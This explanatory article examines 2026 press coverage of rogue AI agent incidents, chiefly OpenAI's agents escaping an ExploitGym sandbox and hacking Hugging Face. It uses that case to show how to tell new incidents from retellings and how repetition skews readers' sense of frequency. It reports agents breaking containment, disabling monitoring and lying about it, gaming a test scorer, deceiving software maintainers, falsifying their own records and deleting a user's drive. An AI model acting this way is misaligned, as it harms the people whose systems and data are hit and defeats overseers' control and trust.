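# News coverage of rogue AI agent incidents: telling new events from retold ones and judging how often they happen

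## What a report of a rogue agent contains

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or browsing the web, with limited human direction. The press calls an agent "rogue" when it acts outside what its operator intended or allowed. The term was common in the summer and autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents left a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Indian Express, more reports of agents breaching their safeguards followed within weeks.

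News outlets covered many of these events several times: when a company admitted them, when investigators published findings, when columnists argued about them, and when somebody compiled a list. Some of the coverage came out months after the agents had acted. Counting headlines therefore gives the wrong number of failures, but a reader who dismisses the headlines as repetition will miss real failures.

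### How an agent works

An agent differs from a chatbot in its use of tools. In The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine*, Karthik Vaidhyanathan, a software engineering researcher at IIIT-Hyderabad, gives the example of air travel. A conventional AI system could find the flights between Hyderabad and Bengaluru, while an agent could compare them, pick one and book it. The agent does this by combining a large language model (a program that learns from a large amount of text to produce more text) with a memory and a way to call other software.

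Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* describes an agent as a loop. A program called a harness sends a language model a prompt containing the task and a request for the next step. The model outputs a suggestion, and the harness carries it out as well as it can with the programs available to it. The harness then sends a new prompt with the result and the relevant history, because the model retains no information between prompts. The loop can run for days without anyone reading the prompts or outputs.

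The damage an agent can do depends on what the harness can access. K Ramarao Kanneganti, chief technology officer of Aganitha AI, described this to The New Indian Express as the difference between giving an agent information and giving it authority. An agent that can only draft an email is less risky than one that can also send it. Because the loop runs unattended, an agent can do something it shouldn't long before anyone finds out.

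### What "going rogue" covers

Journalists call agents "rogue" for very different kinds of behaviour, one of which is exceeding permissions. In March 2026, PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* retold the story of an agent that a research team affiliated with Alibaba was training. The agent began mining cryptocurrency on the team's servers and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The team at first took the security alerts for a conventional break-in.

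Deleting data is another, and it happens to ordinary users. ICAEW, an accountancy body, describes a photographer in Greece who asked the agent in Google's Antigravity, a coding tool, to help sort his files. It erased the entire drive. (He said he was partly to blame, for having trusted it that far.)

Other agents leave a test environment, or "sandbox", a set of computers that the testers have tried to seal off from everything else. The Hugging Face hack is the best-known case.

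The phrase also covers deceiving a user. According to Mint's *Why is AI doing its own thing?*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was told not to disable monitoring while it modified some software. It removed the monitoring anyway and denied it when asked directly, although it had acknowledged in its recorded reasoning that the monitoring was gone.

A single event can be several of these at once. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that an agent in one of its tests tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes the institute's account, in which the agent invented several identities to win over the human maintainer and, when somebody publicly challenged the code, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The agent left the test, exceeded its permissions and deceived people.

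Reports also use the phrase for cases where little went wrong. The PJ Media article also mentions Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, whose members "reportedly" went rogue by founding a fictional religion called "Crustafarianism". It acknowledges that people had deliberately steered some of the agents into saying outrageous things.

### Incident, disclosure, report

An *incident* is one real-world event in which an agent did something it wasn't permitted to do, such as wiping the drive in Greece. The mock religion is hard to count as an incident, regardless of the headline, because it appeared on a network built for agents to chat on.

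A *disclosure* is the first public statement about an incident by a person or organisation with direct knowledge of it. It often comes from the company that ran the agent, but it can also come from the victim or a testing body. Reporters have sometimes mistaken a chatbot's output for a disclosure. Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, describes how outlets around the world reported in January that Elon Musk's company xAI was fixing its safeguards after its chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of girls. The company had made no such statement. A user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology", Reuters had at first treated the output as a statement, and other newsrooms had adapted the Reuters story. Grok could not investigate anything, so its apology gave no information about what xAI knew or planned.

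A *report* is one published item about an incident, such as an article or a post. A *retelling* is a report about an incident that was already public, whether or not it adds facts. In September, OpenAI disclosed six further cases of its models misbehaving. CNN reported the disclosure, and then Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026) summarised it with a link to CNN. There were six incidents, one disclosure and at least two reports. One commentary can also become several reports. In early October, Mapping Ignorance published Deven Desai's essay *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026), and Homeland Security Newswire published a shortened version as *The ‘War Games’ Problem*. Both versions list the same hacks by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google systems, and neither discloses a new one.

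A retelling can still add new information. In August, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an investigation of the Hugging Face hack. The investigation counts as a retelling because the hack had been public well before then, but the public learned from it how many agents had taken part.

### The five dates in a story

A story about an incident can involve up to five dates, as an invented example shows. Larkfield, a haulage company, tells an agent to tidy its invoices by renaming files and never to delete any. The agent deletes 400 of them, treating them as duplicates.

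| Date | What happened on it | At Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The agent acted | It deletes the 400 invoices |
| 9 March | Someone noticed | A bookkeeper looks for one and cannot find it |
| 14 May | Disclosure | Larkfield describes the loss in a post on its website |
| 15 May | First press report | A trade newspaper covers the post |
| 2 September | The present article appeared | A magazine includes the case in a feature on rogue agents |

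Someone who reads the magazine on 2 September learns that an AI agent has wiped a company's invoices. The report is true, but the event happened six months earlier. The disclosure lag, the time from the agent's first out-of-bounds action to public disclosure, was 72 days. If the same person also read about it in the trade newspaper in May and has forgotten the company's name, they will remember Larkfield's single incident in March as two, one in spring and one in autumn.

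In real cases, the first date may be a period of time, and sources may disagree about when it began and ended. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) dates the attacks on Hugging Face from May to late July, while METR's investigators concentrated on a single week in July. The order can also change, since a reporter with a leaked document may publish before the company says anything. The second date often stays private. Techdirt's article describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki as a message board, with edits in late May. The public heard of it in September, though OpenAI had apparently known for months. Readers can count on finding only the last date, which appears at the top of the article and is the least informative of the five.

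### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Many people who write about these incidents dislike the word "rogue", but some of them use it anyway. When William Brangham interviewed the AI critic Gary Marcus for PBS, he asked about "rogue agents", interrupted himself to concede that the term might not be appropriate, and then used it again.

Sellers and Higgins both object to the word "rogue" because of what it means. In *The AI That "Went Rogue"?*, Sellers writes that going rogue ordinarily means breaking away from the authority controlling you and starting on an unauthorised course, as when a military unit stops obeying its commanders. He argues that OpenAI's agent never stopped working on its assigned task, which was to score well on a test. In *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, Higgins (2026) says an agent must independently decide to do something prohibited to count as rogue. OpenAI's agents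 also got into Australian and US government databases, but he sees no sign that anyone had prohibited it.

If that is right, the word "rogue" shifts blame away from the companies. Desai argues that software without stated limits will try every available route to its objective, that computer scientists have known this for decades, and that "rogue" leaves the public thinking the companies could have done little. Newport compares the companies to someone who straps a weedwhacker to a dog to tidy the garden. If the dog jumps the fence and wrecks the neighbours' cars, no sensible person says that the dog went rogue. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist who spoke to The Indian Express, adds that companies call a system autonomous and surprising when the harm is spectacular, but call it a mere tool and say the customer ignored the documentation when the harm is mundane. *We Need to Talk About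 How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) argues more generally that language which presents the system as in control hides the people who built it and the people who use it.

This may also matter in court. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports law firms' view that no court has yet considered how to determine intent when a program, and no human, causes an intrusion. A headline writer who presumes an answer does so before any court has ruled. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026) reports that the Associated Press has warned journalists against humanlike language altogether. The AP prefers that they write about a system's function and performance, the company behind it and the people it might affect.

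The best argument for calling these agents "rogue" is that something did get away from its operators, and accepting it doesn't require believing that agents have minds. Sellers himself, summarising OpenAI's technical report, describes an agent that found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to raise its own permissions, and moved through OpenAI's internal systems until it reached a machine with internet access. Nobody had scripted any of this. Sam Schechner, a technology reporter whom Newport quotes, called it one of the first real instances of "a loss-of-control scenario". *‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026), an essay that otherwise argues against the word, quotes the AI Security Institute as saying of its own incident that it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world".

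Higgins's objection may well hold for the government databases, but it does not hold for Astra, whose instructions ruled out disabling the monitoring. It also applies poorly to sandbox cases, since a sandbox is itself a restriction. The neutral substitute "malfunction" leaves out the fact that these systems worked around an obstacle. *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (Goedecke, 2026) defends humanlike descriptions because they help predict behaviour. Someone who expected OpenAI's agents to act roughly like people would have been less surprised when they formed a hierarchy, or when some of them refused to cooperate. People say that Amazon "wants" something without supposing that it has feelings, and Goedecke thinks they should be free to talk about agents the same way.

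Calling an agent "rogue" doesn't have to excuse the people responsible for it, just as the owner of a runaway lorry is still responsible for its brakes. A March 2026 opinion piece in Fortune says AI systems could "go rogue" and also argues that prosecuting the people who build them should be an option.

Much of the disagreement is about what "loss of control" means. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at UC Berkeley, were sceptical in 2025 that more capable models would necessarily escape human control. The Indian Express reports that the recent incidents have made them revise some of their assumptions, because companies have implemented basic controls less well than they expected and agents have become better at exploiting weak environments. But they also note that the agents were still trying to complete their assigned tasks, that humans could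 intervene, and that there is little evidence so far of agents with persistent goals of their own. A stronger claim would need agents that pursue such goals, resist attempts to stop them, or repeatedly break through the controls meant to contain them. Operators did lose control of particular agents for a time, but it does not follow that people are losing control of AI, and "rogue" in a headline could mean either.

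Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* takes a practical approach to every such account, setting aside what the programs supposedly wanted and looking for what they did. On this reading, "rogue" describes behaviour outside the operator's limits and implies nothing about motive.

### Two questions for the reader

After interpreting the wording of a story like the magazine's piece on Larkfield, a reader still has to work out whether the story describes a new incident or one that was already public. The five dates provide most of the information needed to do this.

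Published counts of agent incidents vary widely. They count different things, and none is a rate, so they don't show how often agents fail. Techdirt's 9 September article counts three major incidents of agents evading containment. Mint cites more than 1,600 reported real-world incidents in 2026 so far, a figure from an observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation. Axios, which Higgins quotes, reported in late September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents, some of them from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave.

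## Why the same incident is reported many times

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production servers, and news outlets were still covering the incident in November. In the meantime, Hugging Face published a statement, OpenAI admitted responsibility, its researchers gave a conference talk, investigators released two long reports, and politicians wrote several letters. Each of these gave editors a reason to run the story again. The later stories contained anywhere from a great deal of new information to none.

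### July: an attack with no known attacker

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) first made the hack public on 16 July. An autonomous agent system got in through a malicious dataset, which made Hugging Face's machines run the attacker's code. It then collected credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems) and spread through several groups of internal computers over a weekend. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model the agents were using. Early coverage, such as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), could not name an attacker either.

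On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were its own and had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The announcement revealed who was responsible and the circumstances, but it was about the same break-in that Hugging Face had described five days earlier.

Some articles made it clearer than others that they were covering the same hack. Scientific American's story about OpenAI's admission made the connection clear by quoting Hugging Face's post at length. AP's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026) opened with an AI system that had hacked "another company", then mentioned an "AI startup" without naming it. Someone who had read the Axios piece on Monday and the top of the AP story on Thursday had no obvious reason to think they were about the same hack.

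A week after its admission, OpenAI updated the same web page to add that, during the Hugging Face incident, the models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. Harici's *OpenAI models exploit system vulnerabilities in rogue four-day cyberattack, triggering safety outcry* reports that a second company had confirmed that the models targeted one of its clients "during the same incident". Politico's headline on the day of the update described the models roaming the internet for four days and staging "a second attack", which makes a second target sound like a later event. Two days later, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) worded it better, since only the disclosures were new.

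But anyone who skipped the update as a repeat of earlier news would have missed other incidents. OpenAI mentioned in brackets that its models had also got into "a few accounts" during other evaluations. Those cases had nothing to do with Hugging Face, and hardly any headlines were about them.

### August: how two models became 700 agents

In early August, many people still thought a single agent was involved. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI on behalf of several states about "OpenAI's agent", which had escaped its test environment and carried out a hacking intrusion lasting several days.

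The next day, OpenAI's researchers spoke at Black Hat, a security conference. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that, weeks before the hack, agents had worked together to exploit a flaw in OpenAI's own testing infrastructure. This was a new fact about an older event. It was arguably a separate incident too, because the agents had used a different flaw against a different target.

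On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) with Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The investigators had spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received over a thousand transcripts of what the agents did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

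These numbers are consistent with the earlier account of two models, because many agents can use the same model at once. Two models can run 700 agents or 70,000. OpenAI still counted two models in its technical report. Hugging Face had described "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" in its first post, but few readers would have understood that this meant hundreds of agents.

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) corrected the earlier figure, reporting that about 700 agents had attacked "instead of one or two". OpenAI had given no count of its own but told the newspaper that METR's was accurate. The article's first sentence places the hack in the previous month, but the headline gives no date. Many people see only the headline, and those who remembered one agent attacking Hugging Face in July could easily have concluded on 27 August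 that 700 more had now attacked it.

Software can also mistake one incident for several. ThreatCluster, a website that automatically groups security news, has an entry called *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), marked as first seen on 19 July, and another called *700 AI Agents Execute Coordinated Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), marked as first seen on 29 August. A third, *700 AI Agents Collaborate in Hugging Face Cyber Attack*, also covers the August findings. Someone counting entries would find three attacks. The second entry includes a timeline that starts in July, but readers have to open the entry to see it.

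The numbers also changed as people repeated them. *The swarm of 1,200 agents that hacked Hugging Face* (2026), from Codely's newsletter for programmers, says every agent on the message board took part in the hack. Callahan, writing for Forkast, gives 1,200 as the total number of agents OpenAI deployed.

| Figure | What it counts, according to METR and Redwood | What others took it for |
|---|---|---|
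| Tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI launched for the test | Callahan puts this number at 1,200 |
| About 1,200 | Agents that took part in the message board | Codely has all of them hacking Hugging Face |
| About 700 | Agents that joined the attack | The Washington Examiner uses it correctly |

A reader who saw these versions separately could mistake them for several attacks of different sizes, but they come from one investigation of one hack.

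Some reporters made telling new details from old ones much easier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, said near the top that OpenAI had already made many of the details public, and later noted that it had first disclosed the message board at Black Hat. This set apart the new findings, which were that OpenAI hadn't known its agents were inside Hugging Face until a week after the event, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22% of the test.

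### September: a new inquiry and some new incidents

On 9 September, two US senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. One of them, Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face hack, which was by then eight weeks old. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he asked 16 questions and wanted answers by 1 October. Axios traced his decision to the findings of OpenAI's own August report. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* quoted him as saying that "new, disturbing evidence" had led to the inquiry, which could suggest that the agents had done something else.

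The other letter, from Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat, is harder to classify. He retold the events of July, then discussed the old German wiki that agents had used as a message board. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts there, and there were signs of activity on other sites. He treated all this as evidence that one "rogue operation" had been larger than OpenAI had acknowledged.

Nolan (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, that the researchers who had looked for such traces believed a different swarm was responsible. OpenAI had authorised this swarm to use the web, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face first had to break out of a sandbox. The authorised agents had used access keys that people had left exposed online to pull data from an FBI crime statistics site. They had also made close to 30 edits between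 May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and swapped more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites.

The September coverage included both a retold hack and events that were new to the public, sometimes in the same document. Readers who skipped Nolan's article because they were tired of Hugging Face would have missed the new events. The article also misdates the Hugging Face hack to August, when the reports came out. A reader who sees both this article and one with the correct date could count one hack as two.

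### How official proceedings keep a story going

Officials had been writing to OpenAI since July. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing on 31 July, and the state attorneys general followed four days later. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) announced on 2 September that neither company's reply was good enough. An inquiry like this can produce news when someone opens it, when the deadline arrives, when the company answers and when the politician is dissatisfied with the answer, even if there has been no new incident since July.

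The letter writers also rely on the press. The August letter from Rep. Greg Casar's office cites Politico's "second attack" headline in a footnote, and Iowa's letter links to articles by Reuters and Tom's Hardware. Blumenthal cites The New York Times and Time. Reporters then write about the letters, so a claim can pass from a newspaper to a letter and into another newspaper. The last version looks better supported than the first because a member of Congress has repeated it, even though nobody has checked it again.

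### November: the hack as an example

By November, writers mostly used the hack as an illustration. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* retold it because Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had suffered disruptions that month. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had said on television that a technology contact of his suspected superintelligence, but added that he was 98% certain the disruptions weren't cyberattacks. The article reports more ordinary explanations, such as a router installation at the aviation agency and a software bug at the bank, and states that officials and the companies had reported no evidence of a link to malicious AI. It still places the July hack beside the November failures, under a headline about critical systems crashing.

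Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf spoke about the hack at Slush, a start-up conference in Helsinki. *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, ETN's Finnish article about his talk, acknowledges that the case was already documented. It leads with his account of how Hugging Face turned to an open model to analyse the attack because safety restrictions had stopped it from using commercial ones. Hugging Face had explained this at length in its post of 16 July.

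Specialist writers used the case in the same way. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* draws lessons from it for heads of security, and *The Hugging Face Incident*, from the newsletter The White Rabbit Report, uses it to introduce an essay about whether machines can think. The newsletter gives the month of the hack and the correct agent counts, so readers should recognize it as a retelling, even though it was still circulating in late November.

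### Copies, rewrites and lists

One story can also appear many times in a single day without any new development. News agencies such as the AP sell the same article to many outlets, which each publish it on their own sites. Broadband Breakfast, a publication about internet policy, ran the AP's July story this way. Columns are also syndicated. One ran in both The Mining Journal and The Alpena News, two Michigan newspapers, so a search finds two articles with the same author and the same facts.

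Rewritten stories are harder to recognize as repeats because the words change. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* covers Hawley's inquiry and credits Reuters for the facts, so it would not be a second source for a reader who had already seen a Reuters story about the inquiry.

Reposts can give old text a new date. A feed hosted at Harvard carried the opening of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues but dated it 31 August, five days after the investigation came out. The wording also differs slightly. Redwood's version describes Ryan Greenblatt as its chief scientist, while the repost describes him as a Redwood staff member contracting with METR. A program that looks only for exact copies could count these as two documents.

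Sometimes an outlet reposts only the headline. NEXTA's *OpenAI’s rogue models roamed the internet for 4 days* reproduced Politico's headline and linked to the article. The same page carried a Gulf News headline about an "experimental AI agent" that had used exposed credentials to access additional online accounts. Both headlines very probably refer to the same OpenAI update, but a reader couldn't tell that from the headlines alone.

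Round-ups combine old and new material by design. In Cyber Magazine's September issue, Nisha's *The Month in Cyber* (2026) called the past few weeks "rife with rogue AI incidents", then described a Black Hat talk from those weeks in which OpenAI's researchers dissected the Hugging Face hack, which had happened earlier. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) turned the August reports into a list three days after they came out. All five discoveries are about one incident, but someone who skims the list could remember them as five separate incidents.

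Journalists also bring up older cases to explain a new one. The Washington Examiner ended its August article by noting that Anthropic and Meta had reported similar incidents in the past month. This helps readers see that OpenAI isn't the only company with the problem, but it also means that every article about one incident can mention two or three others. Articles about those incidents will probably refer to the Hugging Face one too.

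### What research on news waves found

Long before AI agents existed, researchers noticed that news reports of a problem can multiply when the problem itself has not grown. In the classic case, New York's three daily newspapers and five local television stations reported a surge of violence against elderly people in late 1976, and the coverage lasted about seven weeks. *Crime Waves as Ideology* (Fishman, 1978) compared the stories from three news organisations with police statistics. Homicides made up 28% of the stories but less than 1% of recorded crimes against elderly people, and the homicide rate for elderly victims had fallen by 19% from the previous year. Other crimes against elderly people had risen, but so had crimes against everyone else.

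Fishman argued that editors need themes to organise the news. Once "crimes against the elderly" was a theme, a mugging that no one would have reported a month earlier became another instance of it. Newsrooms picked up the theme by watching their competitors. They also had a steady supply of cases, partly because officers in a special police unit for robberies of elderly people were glad to talk to reporters.

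Kepplinger and Habermeier (1995), in *The Impact of Key Events on the Presentation of Reality*, compared German press coverage before and after several spectacular "key events". After a key event, newspapers reported more events of the same kind, even where those events had not become more common, so the coverage could give the false impression that they had.

Vasterman (2005), in *Media-Hype*, describes a news wave that starts with one event and grows through the media's own coverage. Reporters look for similar incidents, and officials and interest groups respond to the coverage. These responses also become news, and the wave can continue long after the event is over.

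Much of this fits the coverage in 2026. The Hugging Face hack was a key event, and Hawley's inquiry was an official response that became news. "Rogue AI" is a theme in Fishman's sense, and it is loose enough that IBTimes UK included a router installation under it.

But these studies are mainly about how newsrooms choose among events already available to report. In 2026, people also started looking for events that nobody outside the companies knew about. OpenAI wrote on 28 July that it was finding more cases in its review. Independent researchers searched the web for traces of agents, and Nolan reported that the list of affected sites was growing as more people joined the search. Blumenthal asked OpenAI for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised. A full answer alone could produce a burst of headlines, as could any disclosure that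 covers several incidents at once.

A rise in reports after July is therefore partly a result of better searching. The incidents found this way are real and were new to most readers, so they aren't just media hype, but they don't show that agents began to misbehave more often after July. For example, the edits to the chemistry wiki ran from May to July and reached the news in September. Blumenthal quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that the hack felt like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". If that is accurate, the hack mostly drew attention to incidents that were already happening.

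It's also possible that failures really did become more frequent, because companies were running more agents and the agents were more capable. Fishman could roughly settle the question for New York with police figures, but there are no equally convenient figures for AI agents. After OpenAI failed to disclose the activity on the German wiki, some experts called for rules requiring companies to disclose such incidents, according to Nolan. Until companies have to do that, the number of reports will depend heavily on who is looking and what they decide to publish.

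### What the follow-ups corrected

The first account of the Hugging Face hack was wrong or incomplete in important ways, and people found this out because OpenAI, outside investigators and reporters kept returning to the incident. Repeated coverage also has drawbacks, including that it may distort readers' sense of how common these failures are.

In July, OpenAI wrote that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test solutions. Fortune (2026) repeated this when it covered Hugging Face's detailed account at the end of the month. METR and Redwood corrected this explanation, finding that the agents could already produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could get it to accept answers they had obtained by cheating. Locking away the answer key would therefore not have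 removed the main reason for the attack.

OpenAI's account of how it detected the hack changed too. In its July post, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the unusual activity internally. That was true, but the August report also describes warnings from before the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff took Artifactory offline after finding that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the events that led to the hack began the next day. The company conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing to test,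 a charge he could hardly have made from the July post alone.

Follow-up coverage was also useful because the investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues said that they had focused on the week from 7 to 13 July and that OpenAI could redact non-public information, though they believed they had disclosed any redactions important to their conclusions. Blumenthal asked OpenAI why it had provided data for such a short period, and Casar complained that the company had still not released the agents' logs. They may not get satisfactory answers, but a company is more likely to give them if people keep asking in public.

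In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach sensibly argues that changes in the official accounts aren't evidence that public reporting failed. Reporting would fail if organisations changed their claims silently, whereas a dated correction shows what they knew at the time, what changed and why. OpenAI's July post partly meets this standard. Its later updates are dated and appear above the original text, but that text still gives the first explanation of the motive, and a reader has to follow the link to the August findings to learn that investigators had revised it.

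Even a recent article can repeat an outdated account, and many retellings of this incident do. ThreatCluster's late August entry and the Infosecurity Magazine piece both say the agents attacked to obtain test solutions, although METR and Redwood had already published their finding.

Readers who stop following an incident early can miss new facts about it. In late July, Newport, who blames the companies and not the agents, saw no surprising new capability in the hack, because the systems in an ExploitGym test are built to get around restrictions and hack into servers. His reading was reasonable given what was public then, and OpenAI turned out to have been sloppier than he knew. But a reader who accepted his reading and ignored the August coverage as repetition would not have learned that hundreds of agents coordinated the attack, or that some falsified parts of the records of their own actions.

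## How repeated reports affect readers' sense of frequency

Repeated coverage, such as that of the Hugging Face hack, can lead readers to think that one incident was several, or to take ten articles as ten confirmations of a claim that all ten copied from one company's post. Psychologists have studied versions of both mistakes since the 1970s, using causes of death, invented policies and fake news articles. They didn't ask participants how often AI agents fail, so applying the results to rogue agents involves some guesswork.

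### Causes of death and the local newspaper

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people in Oregon how common 41 causes of death were in the United States. In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, said which of two causes killed more people and by how much. They generally chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some large mistakes. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students chose strokes. The students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

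In another experiment, 74 people estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. The researchers compared these estimates with coverage in 184 days of issues of the local daily newspaper, the Eugene Register-Guard, from 1975. The newspaper never mentioned 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. It reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although homicide was rarer.

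The newspaper's coverage helped predict which causes of death people would misjudge. For each cause, the researchers measured how far people's estimate was above or below the typical estimate for a cause that common. The correlation between this error and the number of deaths the newspaper reported was just under 0.6, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. No other single measure predicted the error better, including how often people said they had heard about the cause in the media.

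People overestimated some causes of death and underestimated others. Diabetes killed about 39,000 Americans a year, but the typical estimate was about 2,100 in one group and 1,000 in the other. If people judge AI agents in the same way, they will overestimate how often spectacular hacks happen and underestimate how often dull failures do, such as wiped drives, which rarely make the news.

A companion study by Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic in 1979 also compared news coverage with deaths. *Charting Death*, a web page about the same question, quotes their finding that there were about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases combined. According to the quotation, diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicides. The death rates that Lichtenstein and colleagues used give a ratio of about 92, so someone probably added a zero when copying the figure.

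These findings don't prove that the newspaper caused the errors, because the researchers didn't control what anyone read. The same qualities may make a tornado both easy to remember and likely to be reported. People also generally overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, perhaps because they started from a middling number and didn't adjust it enough. And their estimates matched the true death rates much more closely than the newspaper's coverage did, with a correlation of about 0.9, compared with only 0.33 for the number of deaths reported in the paper.

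### Later studies found less effect on readers

News coverage still doesn't reflect what people usually die from. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) summarises Our World in Data's comparison of American deaths in 2023 with stories in The New York Times, The Washington Post and Fox News, using a searchable database of news articles. Homicides and drug overdoses got a lot of coverage relative to the number of deaths, while heart disease and cancer got little.

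It is much less clear that this distorts what people believe. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched 816 articles for attempts to repeat the Oregon study and found two that measured both media coverage and people's estimates. One, published by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues in 2005, questioned 45 people in Germany, and the other, from 2012, questioned 85 in Switzerland. Pachur sorted the causes of death into dramatic ones, such as floods and homicide, and undramatic ones, such as diabetes, then compared how each ranked in the media, in people's estimates and in the actual statistics.

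The media gave too much prominence to dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but people overestimated them relative to undramatic ones only in the original American data. Together, the three sets of results were about seven times as likely if drama made no difference to people's estimates as if it did. The deaths people knew of in their own social circles predicted their estimates well, while media coverage added little once Pachur had accounted for those deaths and the true frequencies.

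This is good evidence against the idea that people simply think the most reported risks are the most common, but it isn't conclusive. The samples were small, and Pachur was an author of both later studies. Comparing ranks can also miss errors of size. If everyone thinks there are ten times as many homicides as there are, they may still rank homicide correctly. Pachur adds that the media could still affect how much people worry about a risk, even if they estimate its frequency well.

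Readers may judge the frequency of rogue agent incidents less accurately than that of causes of death. Most adults know people who have died of heart disease or cancer, so they can check the news against their own experience. Far fewer know somebody whose AI agent broke into another company, so most readers may have only the news for examples. Programmers who use agents every day can judge better, at least for the ordinary failures that happen to their colleagues. Pachur's results suggest that they would rely on what they have seen at work, although these studies didn't ask about AI agents.

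### One person who says the same thing three times

Repetition can also affect people who recognise it as repetition. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, gave 177 students comments from a supposed focus group of New Jersey homeowners about preserving open land. Some students read one homeowner's comment. Others read three comments in favour, either all from the same man or from three different men. The students then estimated what share of the state's homeowners supported the idea.

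| What the students read | Average estimate of support |
|---|---|
| One comment from one person | 57% |
| Three comments from one person | 66% |
| Three comments from three people | 72% |

One man repeating his opinion had more than half the effect of three men expressing the same opinion. But students might reasonably have thought that he was making new points, or that he kept talking because the others were nodding. To remove these explanations, the next experiment had 305 students read an email from a member of a fictional Belgian political party. Some saw the same email three times on the page, as if the software had malfunctioned. They estimated that 44% of the party shared the writer's view, compared with 38% among those who saw it once. The difference remained when Weaver and colleagues looked only at people who knew that the three emails were identical and came from one person.

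They think this happens because repetition makes an idea feel familiar, and people use that feeling to judge how common something is without checking where it came from. In a further experiment, 196 students had to recognise words flashed on a screen. Those who had read three comments about open land recognised related words, such as "tree" and "nature", more quickly than those who had read one. The quicker people were, the more support they tended to estimate. This link only narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the explanation is less certain than the effect itself.

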